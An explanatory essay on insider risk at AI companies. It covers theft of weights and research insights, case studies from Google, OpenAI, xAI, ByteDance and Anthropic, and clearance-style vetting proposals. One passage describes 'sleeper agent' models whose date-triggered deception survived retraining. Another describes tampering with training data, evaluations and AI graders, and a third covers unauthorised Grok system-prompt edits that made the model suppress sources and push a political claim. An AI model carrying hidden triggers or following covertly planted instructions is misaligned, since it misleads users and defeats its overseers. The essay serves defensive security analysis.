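# Insider threats at AI companies: judging people's character and limiting what anyone can do alone

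## What is an insider, and what can one do at an AI company?

An insider is someone whom an organisation has given access to something valuable. Insiders include employees, executives, contractors and outside technicians who hold a password to the servers. Insider risk is the harm that may result from giving people this access. Banks, armies and intelligence services have always had to manage it. Companies that build advanced AI systems now must too, because some of their staff can reach files and tools that a rival firm or a hostile state would want.

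Definitions differ on whether someone must do wrong to count as an insider. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) requires only access. Its *Defining Insider Threats* counts as an insider "any person who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, which includes people who left years ago. It defines the threat separately, as the potential for such a person to use that access or understanding to harm the organisation. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes an older federal definition, from the National Insider Threat Task Force in 2012, under which the insider may do the harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The paper summarises the official view as authorised access plus an action that does damage.

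Paul Martin, a personnel security specialist at Coventry University, uses "insider" in a harsher sense. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Similarly, one definition in the *insider* entry of the glossary published by NIST, the US standards agency, covers only people who use their access in ways that whoever granted it did not approve. On that usage, a new employee is not an insider unless she came to do harm. A company deciding whether to give somebody access needs the neutral sense, since nobody has betrayed anything yet. Martin and Mercer's account of insider risk is still useful. They treat it as the security risk that arises from trusting people. An organisation gives people things it values so that they can work, and doing so exposes it to harm.

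Insiders can cause harm deliberately or through carelessness. A malicious insider may act for money, out of a grievance or on behalf of a foreign government. Among careless insiders, CISA separates negligent employees, who know the rules and ignore them (for example, by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door), from those who make honest mistakes, such as mistyping an email address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. CISA's list has no separate entry for coerced insiders, who knowingly do harm because somebody has threatened them or their families. Martin and Mercer include them through a scale of outside influence, which runs from people who act on their own account to people whom a hostile state manipulates, directs or coerces. Coercion is a difficult case for anyone who judges insiders by character, because an honest person whose family has been threatened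 can do as much damage as a thief.

### What there is to copy, leak or spoil

The asset that gets the most attention is the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a thief who copied them would need only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. The architecture is the structure into which the numbers fit, and the thief might infer it from the weights themselves. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing some 750 words with a finished model costs less than half a cent. Those prices are for models that have long since been overtaken, but the weights are worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than making one. The theft is also hard to undo. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney,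 Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that a stolen model leaves the developer's control entirely, so whoever holds it can train away its safety measures and use it unmonitored.

Source code and research insights are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. It might be a new architecture, a better way of cleaning training data, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. An employee can leak an insight as easily by talking as by sending a file.

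Besides stealing from the company, an insider with access to the training pipeline (the data, code and tests that produce a model) could change the models it builds. Delaney and colleagues write that a saboteur could interfere with the synthetic data on which a model first trains, the practice tasks that later shape its behaviour, the evaluations meant to catch faults, and the AI graders that score its work. They warn that such changes could be hard to detect and could compound, since models help to produce the material for their successors.

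Experiments can partly show how hard it is to remove behavior that an insider has planted in a model. Among their examples of AI insiders, Martin and Mercer mention "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to behave differently from a certain date onward. The researchers then tried to train the deception out, and some of it survived. Martin and Mercer present this as a case of a machine going bad, but it equally shows what a person could plant. The researchers had the access that a saboteur inside the company would have, but they also knew what to remove and where to look, which a company facing a saboteur might not.

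Safeguards are a smaller target and easier to change. They include the filters that screen requests and the training that makes a model refuse dangerous ones. A related target is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions in ordinary text that the company places before whatever the user types. Someone who could edit it alone could make a model push a political line or stop declining certain questions, and the change would reach every user of that product at once, with no new training. Delaney and colleagues count an updated system prompt among the minor changes that do not by themselves call for a new risk assessment. That seems right for routine edits, but a company that decides how closely to review a change based on its size would tend to miss a harmful edit like this.

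Some insiders can use models that the public has not seen. Companies use their newest systems internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Some staff also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product, because testers need to learn what a model can do when it does not refuse. Delaney and colleagues worry that an insider could use such a model to develop a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack. She would be misusing a tool the company gave her, without copying or altering anything, and her sessions might superficially look much like those of a colleague who tests the model for these dangers. How much this adds to what she could do anyway depends on how much more capable the internal model is than the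 ones on public sale, so Delaney and colleagues ask companies to measure that gap.

### Why weights and insights need different protection

Weights are easier to defend because the files are large, running to terabytes by RAND's estimate. One terabyte is equivalent to about five hundred million pages of plain text, and network monitoring can detect and block a transfer of that size. Few people need to read the whole file, either. Most work with a model consists of sending it inputs and getting outputs back, and an interface can allow that without letting anyone copy the weights. A company can therefore keep the weights on a limited set of servers and off every laptop, a rule that RAND introduces at the second of its five security levels. The main difficulty is that a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet around the clock, so the company can't keep the weights entirely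 offline.

An insight lacks these features, which makes it harder to protect. RAND observed in 2024 that even a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the same insight exists at once in code, a design document, a slide for executives, and the memory of the people who worked it out, so locking down one copy does little to protect the others. Even a valuable insight can be small. Someone could give away the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in a phone call or at a party.

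Twenty specialists at a RAND workshop in May 2025 rated how feasible various attacks would be for attackers of different strength. They were consistently most concerned about human sources, meaning bribery, extortion, planted job applicants, and above all employees who let things slip in conversation or in a conference talk. The ranking reflects the judgement of a small group and doesn't count actual leaks, but it fits what one would expect of information that people carry in their heads.

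Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means that each person knows only what her work requires and as few people as possible know the whole. This hinders research more than guarding a server does, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. Against the most capable states, the study's measures extend to on-site living quarters and travel restrictions. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be effective and very expensive, but disagreed about whether any given company's secrets justified the expense.

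A thief who steals a model's weights gets a working model immediately, but only that model. One who steals an insight gets nothing to run, but he can apply it to every model he trains afterwards if he has the computing power, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who obtained it before publication would have had no product, but could have made each of his own later models markedly more usable. Such insights can be valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company might therefore reasonably fear that one sort of insider would sell its weights to whoever can pay for servers, and that another would take its insights to a new employer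 that already has a laboratory.

### One engineer, two questions

Suppose an engineer asks for access to the weight store, the servers where her company keeps its models. The software that loads models onto customer-facing machines has a bug, and she thinks she could find it faster by reading the model files directly.

A security team can use character-based inference to decide whether to give a person access. The team checks whether she described her past jobs accurately, whether she has broken security rules before, and whether she has debts or ties that an outsider could exploit. From these facts, the team infers whether she will misuse the access, and grants or refuses it.

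The other response is to ask what she could do alone. This means checking whether she could copy the whole file to her own machine or alter it without a colleague's approval, and whether anyone would find out. The company may discover that she doesn't need the files she asked for, only a tool that runs tests on them and returns the results, with a second person to sign off if the tool isn't enough. This is institutional control, a rule or technical measure that limits what a person can do with access, whatever their character, so it would also apply to the most trusted person at the company.

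The strongest argument for judging employees' character starts with the people who run the controls. Someone has to administer the store of model weights, write the approval rules and hold the emergency keys, and if the company assigns others to watch these people, it must trust the watchers too. Character also matters for protecting research insights, since a scientist's discretion may be the only thing that keeps an idea from a competitor. Finally, a hostile employee has years to look for a gap in the controls, so it costs less to avoid hiring one than to defend against one.

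The case for limiting what an engineer can do alone rests on how little anyone knows about what people will do later. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. If so, a check at hiring comes too early to find anything on most future offenders. Known cases may mislead here, though, because well-trained infiltrators are the most likely to stay undetected. A limit on copying also protects against an engineer who is careless or being blackmailed, and against an outsider who has stolen her password. The company can test the limit by hiring people to attack it, but it can't test someone's character this way. Any forecast about an individual also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the whole group who will misuse their access.

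Official guidance combines judging people with limiting their access. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, an effective programme rates the risk that individual insiders pose, and controls and tracks access to limit both deliberate and accidental harm. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence that AI companies should give regulators in a similar way, with vetting under "motive" and access controls under "opportunity". They think neither is enough, because even excellent vetting will miss some foreign agents and controls must account for insiders backed by an intelligence service. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its own security standard was not meant to stop sophisticated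 insiders.

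## What have insiders at AI companies done so far?

Courts and companies have published details of only a few insider incidents at AI companies. Two have long court records. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of stealing trade secrets. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, over a hidden recording device, and he has pleaded not guilty. For the incidents at ByteDance, xAI and Anthropic, the main accounts come from the companies or the press. For each incident, it helps to ask what the company could have known before it gave the person access, which control was missing or failed, and how anyone found out.

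### Copying files on the way out

Ding moved to the US in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. His job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where Google trains its AI models.

Ding began copying the material in May 2022, three years after Google hired him. Over nearly a year he uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the software that lets chips exchange data, and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train one large model. The trade secrets in the case concerned how to build the systems that train models, and none were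 model weights.

A background check in 2019 could hardly have found his ties to Chinese companies, which seem to have begun in 2022. That June, about three weeks after the first upload, a young company in China offered to make him its chief technology officer, the Justice Department alleged when it announced his arrest. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and helped the company raise money there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own AI company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but he did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

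Google already had controls that should have made this harder. According to the Justice Department's original indictment, automated tools and analysts monitored Google's network for malicious activity. The system would raise an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the employee logged in from another. Google also told staff to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited the network access of anyone travelling to China. Only employees whose duties related to the secret documents could read them.

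That last rule did not stop Ding, because his duties did relate to the files. Once he could read them, no control kept him from sending them to his own account, month after month. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his usual building, so the door records made it look as if he was at work.

Google began to find out in early December 2023, when, according to the original indictment, it noticed a new upload and questioned Ding. He signed a statement that he had deleted the files but did not mention the hundreds he had taken before. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Fortune (2024) reported, Google officials learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. They then reviewed surveillance footage and discovered the trick with the badge, more than nineteen months after the first upload.

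In the talk, Ding claimed on a slide to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips, according to The Wire China. He might have gone uncaught for longer if he had kept quiet about his new company.

The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Espionage requires that the thief know or intend that a foreign government will benefit, and in August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts for lack of evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft counts stand, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which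 the judge thought too low for such a systematic theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October 2026 the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him.

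xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar complaint about an engineer who was leaving for a rival. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal device shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. xAI said that it discovered the copying afterwards, when it reviewed security logs. These are one side's claims in a civil suit. If they are true, Li resembles Ding in one useful respect, since Ding moved the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. A company knows when someone has handed in their notice, but by then the copying may be over.

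### The recording device at OpenAI

The Alfozan case has not gone to trial, and everything below about his conduct is an allegation. OpenAI hired him as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the Justice Department's press release on the complaint, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company concluded that somebody had put it there about two days earlier. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, where the company's leaders met with each other, government officials and business partners.

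The room had no camera at the time, so no footage shows anyone installing the device. According to the FBI affidavit described in Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026), cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room on ten different days in September. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports half a dozen occasions. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room. The FBI alleges that this camera filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff found a second recording board in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

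Prosecutors allege that several weeks before the discovery, Alfozan asked one of OpenAI's internal AI tools about the company's meeting rooms and where outside partners usually met, which may have been an earlier sign. Gioino asked OpenAI whether those questions had alerted anyone, but had received no answer when her article appeared. The questions could easily have gone unnoticed, because employees ask about meeting rooms all the time.

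The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out where the device came from and who had planted it. It also said it had "no indications" so far that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in an executive meeting room could capture conversations about research results, product plans and negotiations, which controls on stored model weights don't protect.

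Alfozan's career would have looked excellent to a recruiter. He studied at MIT and Berkeley, spent five years at Meta and became a permanent resident of the US in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. A venture capital firm in Riyadh lists him as a partner, and he has spoken on a podcast about eventually returning to Saudi Arabia to work. An employer could reasonably ask about such an outside role because it might create a conflict of interest, but the role would be a weak basis for predicting that someone will bug a conference room. What OpenAI asked him before hiring him is not public.

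Prosecutors have brought a single charge against the engineer, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors pointed to a one-way ticket to Riyadh and to frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both.

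His first lawyer, William Pernik, answered that Alfozan had booked the trip in advance, that the allegations were completely out of character and that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. Alfozan was in court that day and pleaded not guilty, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Prosecutors had also emphasized that his wife left with their baby the day after his arrest, on tickets they linked to a Saudi military official. His new lawyer, David Rizk, said the official was her brother-in-law and she had left because of a visa problem.

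In mid-November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign state, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But on 23 November they said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They said many of the recordings involved what may be trade secrets. They also reported finding a photograph of a confidential partnership document on his phone, and said he had apparently uploaded some of the recordings to an online storage service.

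If those dates are right, the recording had gone on for weeks before anyone looked behind the television, and the device that staff found there accounted for only the last part of it. The defence disputes that this was foreign spying. In a filing of 20 November, Rizk wrote that his client had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had given investigators access to his phone.

On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Times of Israel. Rizk predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would prove illusory. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, again citing his communications with Saudi officials, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors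 Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Tampering with a model

Ding took information, and prosecutors say that Alfozan did too. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has accused an intern of damaging its work. It announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed him that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It denied that he had harmed its commercial products, and said online rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. Interns are among the people a company knows least about, so it is important to limit what they can change on their own.

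Two incidents at xAI involved the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation and circumvented the company's review process. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

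Users noticed both changes quickly because the effects were public and clumsy. A subtler instruction, or one that took effect only on rare questions, might have stayed in place far longer. xAI named nobody in either case, so outsiders cannot check whether an employee really acted alone, and an embarrassed company has reason to say that one did.

In the April 2026 incident at Anthropic, according to press reports, people outside the company used a contractor's account to access and use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. A developer that vets its own employees carefully may still know little about a supplier's employees, and anyone logged in to an account can use the access it provides.

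| Case and status | What was knowable before access | Control missing or bypassed | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google: convicted of trade-secret theft, appealing | No warning sign public; his known ties to Chinese companies began three years after hiring | He could send files he was allowed to read to a personal account; a colleague scanned his badge | Google noticed a late upload, then learned of his investor talk |
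| Li, xAI: allegations in a civil suit | Unclear | Allegedly, he could copy files to a personal device | The company's review of security logs |
| Alfozan, OpenAI: charged, pleaded not guilty | His career and a role at a Riyadh investment firm; what OpenAI asked is not public | No camera in the room; allegedly, he entered without authority | Staff found the device |
| Intern, ByteDance: dismissed and sued | Unclear | Unclear | Online rumours preceded the company's statement; how it identified him is unclear |
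| Grok prompt, February 2025: company's account | Not public | One employee could change the prompt without approval | Users found the instruction |
| Grok prompt, May 2025: company's account | Not public | Somebody circumvented the review | Users noticed strange answers |
| Claude Mythos Preview: press reports | Unclear | Outsiders used a contractor's account | Press reports |

### What so few cases cannot show

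Ding's case shows that restricting documents to people who need them does not stop one of those people from misusing them, and xAI's own account of the May 2025 incident confirms that an employee can get around a review process. One case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but these seven incidents don't establish how often that happens.

An incident enters the public record only if somebody detects it and somebody discloses it. The seven known incidents imply a total of about ten if 70% become public, but about a hundred if only 7% do, and nothing in the cases favours either figure. Companies have reasons to settle these matters quietly, and an engineer who describes a training method to a friend at a rival firm leaves nothing to detect. The record therefore probably understates leaks by word of mouth, which were among the main worries of the specialists at RAND's workshop. Nobody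 can calculate a rate of incidents either, because there is no reliable count of how many people had comparable access and did no harm.

The known offenders are also probably less careful than the unknown ones. Ding promoted himself on stage while he still worked at Google, and whoever edited Grok's prompt made a change whose effects millions of users could see. A company that designed its defences around these cases would be preparing for people who are fairly easy to catch.

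Vetting and controls both failed in these cases, but a list of incidents contains only each method's failures. Applicants whom a company turned down never had the chance to steal anything from it, and an upload that a filter blocked rarely becomes a court case. A company therefore cannot use such a list to conclude that either method generally fails, or to judge which prevents more harm.

The description of a case can also change. In the spring of 2026, Ding stood convicted of economic espionage for China, but by September that was no longer true. US officials presented Alfozan's arrest as a matter of national security, but six weeks later prosecutors said they had no evidence of espionage. They may still find some. Until a court decides his case, it is poor evidence about what motivates insiders and even weaker evidence about foreign staff in general.

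Hindsight distorts judgments about what could have been known before an arrest. Reporters search the suspect's past afterward, and a partnership in Riyadh or a wish to return home starts to look like a clue. Nobody does the same search on colleagues who were never suspected, many of whom may also have outside roles, foreign relatives and plans to leave. To learn whether such facts predict misuse, researchers would have to compare people who misused their access with people who had the same access and did not.

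## How do organisations decide whom to trust?

Employers have to decide whom to let in before that research is done. The US government uses the security clearance, a formal finding that a person may see classified information. RAND's guide for applicants quotes the official definition of vetting, a process for making sure that people who work for the government "can be trusted", both at hiring and throughout their service. Recent proposals for vetting staff at AI companies borrow heavily from the clearance.

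### One applicant for a clearance

Before hiring for a classified project, an agency grades each post by how much damage its holder could do, and the grade determines how closely investigators look at the person hired. That person first completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and any trouble with the police. Investigators take fingerprints and compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For the most sensitive posts, they also interview the person and people who know them, and some agencies add a polygraph test. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers at the security company Irregular, RAND and elsewhere, lists foreign travel, mental health treatment and social media among the other things investigators examine.

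The only problem the investigators find is that she lost her job at twenty-four and ran up $30,000 of credit-card debt, which she finished repaying at twenty-nine. They report the debt, and a trained official called an adjudicator decides what it means by applying the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. These guidelines come from the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees clearances as the Security Executive Agent.

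The guidelines cover thirteen areas: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. For each area, they explain why it matters, which facts might disqualify someone and which might excuse them. Under foreign influence, for example, a large business interest abroad counts against an applicant if it could expose her to pressure, while deep and long-standing ties to the United States count in her favour.

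The adjudicator weighs all the reliable information he can find about a person, good and bad, and decides whether she is "an acceptable security risk". This description comes from *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), a factsheet by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most background investigations. Officials call this approach the whole-person concept, and it uses no points system or passing score. A clearance therefore means that the risk of trusting her was judged tolerable, though she might still do harm.

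Adjudicators use nine factors to decide how much any piece of conduct should count, and most of them help this applicant. She owed a serious sum, but she fell into debt only once, ten years ago, when she was young. She borrowed because she had lost her job, so she had little choice and no dishonest motive. Since then she has repaid everything and lived within her salary, which makes a repeat less likely. Because she no longer owes anything, a foreign agent cannot offer to settle her debts in return for documents. An adjudicator would probably clear her on this point.

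If she had left the debt off the form, she could have lost the clearance for lying, even though disclosing the debt would have done her no harm. The procedure relies on applicants to supply information about themselves, and the Security Executive Agent treats a deliberate, material falsehood as a significant concern that may predict how someone will handle secrets. This gives honest people a good reason to be candid, but it is less effective against a trained infiltrator, who arrives with a clean history and well-rehearsed answers.

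If she still owed the money, the adjudicator could approve or refuse her outright, or approve her with a warning that further trouble might cost her the clearance. If the problem was serious enough to justify refusal but the agency could manage the risk, he could recommend an exception with conditions. So even in clearance decisions, officials sometimes make up for doubts about a person by limiting what can go wrong.

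Officials may approve an applicant only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, and any doubt counts against her. The government accepts that this rule will turn away some harmless people in order to keep out a few dangerous ones. Doubts about allegiance are also hard to answer, because the guidelines list signs of disloyalty but no positive test for loyalty that an applicant could pass, even if she can explain a suspicious friendship.

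The Security Executive Agent justifies all this effort by saying that "no amount of oversight or security procedures can replace the self-discipline and integrity" of the person with access. This argument is more convincing for what a cleared engineer knows, which only her discretion protects, than for files that her computer blocks her from copying.

### Suspending access without blame

Someone who deserves a clearance may still be temporarily unfit to work with a dangerous weapon. The US armed forces therefore add a second judgement for people with nuclear duties, the Personnel Reliability Program. Members need a clearance. According to President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, they must also be US citizens, know the job fully, and have an official verify their reliability. The government reinvestigates them every five years.

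Most of the judging happens between those investigations. The Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) makes the commander solely responsible for whether each member is fit for duty. A certifying official has to observe members frequently. Members agree to let that official and military doctors review their medical, police, employment and credit records, and they must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might make someone unreliable. If a member has not been observed for a while, the official makes up for it with measures such as an extra interview, a drug test or a credit check.

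The programme can also suspend people from work without finding them at fault. Suppose a technician starts taking a painkiller that makes her drowsy. A doctor tells the certifying official, who can suspend her from nuclear duties until she finishes the course. Permanent removal, or decertification, is a separate procedure that needs a second official's approval, and a member can later be reinstated if the reason for removal no longer applies. If a member has confidentially reported a sexual assault and is not fit for duty, the Department of Defense lets the doctor request her suspension without telling the certifying official what happened.

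In other respects the programme is harsher than the clearance. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), a news site for people with clearances, members must be removed if they have ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks. An adjudicator deciding on a clearance could take into account that an applicant tried LSD once at eighteen, but her age at the time makes no difference for a nuclear post. Members must also be removed if the certifying official loses confidence in their reliability, which leaves a great deal to one person's opinion.

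AI companies would benefit from copying the practice of suspending people without blame. A manager may notice that an engineer with access to the model weights is exhausted, in a bitter dispute over pay, or getting strange messages from someone who knows where her parents live. If he can only accuse her or do nothing, he will often do nothing. Colleagues would also report their worries more readily if the usual result was a few weeks on other work. The pause must do little harm to the person who takes it, because an engineer who expects to lose her project will hide her troubles. This is difficult to arrange at a company where the best research requires the newest model.

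Other parts of the programme don't transfer to a private employer. A commander sees his people daily and can use their medical records, which a private employer has no general right to read. Even if employers had that right, staff who knew their therapist's notes might reach the security team would have a reason to avoid therapy.

### Matching the check to the access

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for vetting at AI companies. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that wants companies to be able to reach SL5. This is the highest of RAND's security levels and means protection against the top operations of the most capable states. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed, but the draft doesn't claim that they endorse it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The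 Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, so no company should be assumed to work this way yet.

The draft gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close its holder gets to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the model weights. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use.

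| Level | Checks | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the person and her references | Also to give notice of travel and obtain a second person's approval for critical operations |
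| SenL-5 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the person and her references | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The company would repeat the checks every eighteen months at the lowest level and every thirteen at the highest, and sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring raises a concern. People in nuclear posts are reinvestigated only every five years, but a commander watches them in between, and an AI company has no commander to do that. Custodians may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, but two authorised people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve critical operations partly because they doubt that private vetting can catch a sophisticated adversary.

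Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article from July 2026, applies the same principle more sparingly. It proposes adapting the technology control plans that defence contractors and chip makers use to decide who may see export-controlled technology. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search for their names on government lists. Anyone who queries unreleased models, or tests models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, would go through a review of "substantive contacts". This term from US arms-export rules covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business ties there, and other conduct suggesting that someone might pass technology on. The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the fullest checks, modelled on SEAD 4 and repeated after hiring.

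The two plans differ on how much to ask of everybody else. Under the SL5 draft, even a recruiter with no access to any model would hand over a detailed account of her life. One reason for this is that people with modest access may still know valuable research ideas. But the forms would also be worth stealing, because a hostile intelligence service could use them to find employees with debts or relatives abroad. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the background-investigation records of about 21.5 million people. For most staff, the lighter check in Just Security's proposal seems the better choice.

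Both plans work only if the company knows what each job allows someone to do. A list of sensitive posts will include the people who look after the weights, but it could easily miss a junior member of the product team who can edit the system prompt. Companies would do better to list harmful actions first, find out who could carry out each one, and grade those people, whatever their job titles.

### Letting in outside users

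Companies also have to decide which customers to trust with less restricted models. A security engineer who wants to fix a flaw in her employer's software may first need to show how an attacker could exploit it. A model trained to refuse help with attacks may refuse her too. OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to deal with this. Individuals can apply by verifying their identity, and businesses can request access for whole teams. OpenAI reserves even more permissive models for security researchers it selects.

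An identity check establishes much less than a clearance does. OpenAI learns that the applicant is a real person with a particular name, or that a known business vouches for her. It then has to infer that she will use the model for defence. That inference has some basis, because a person who has given her real name risks a ban or a police investigation if she misuses the model, and a business has a reputation to protect. But nobody has looked into her debts or interviewed her former colleagues. If she asks the model to find a weakness in some software, the request looks the same whether she means to repair the weakness or exploit it.

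OpenAI still forbids approved users to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission, and it continues to monitor for suspicious use. Monitoring matters because verification covers the person who opened the account, but someone else may use it, as reportedly happened with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

An episode two months later showed that a company may know too little about its ordinary customers to judge their character. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, according to Just Security, so it suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

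### What companies cannot see

Commercial background checks usually cover only criminal records and past jobs, according to Gekker and colleagues. Government investigators can ask about far more, and lying to them can be a crime, whereas someone who lies to an employer usually risks only the job. The government also has intelligence files, so an official may be able to discover that an applicant's old friend works for a foreign intelligence service. A company might miss this however much it spent on private investigators.

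Gekker and colleagues support their case for deeper checks with two examples, but neither fits perfectly. In the first, North Korean workers used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote technology jobs in the US. Some relied on "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the company's computers running so that the worker appears to be in the country. These employers failed to establish who the applicant was, and meeting the applicant in person might have helped as much as studying their finances. The second example is Linwei Ding, whose known ties to Chinese companies began only after Google had hired him, so his case is better evidence for repeating checks than for making the first one deeper.

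The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted were only moderately enthusiastic about stronger background checks, ranking them tenth for cost-effectiveness and leaving them out of their ten most important priorities. The agenda describes two ways for the government to help. The government could extend security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, which would also let companies receive classified warnings about threats, but would require specialist staff and might slow research. Or it could run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The second option would more directly provide what companies lack, and it would not bring every researcher into classified work.

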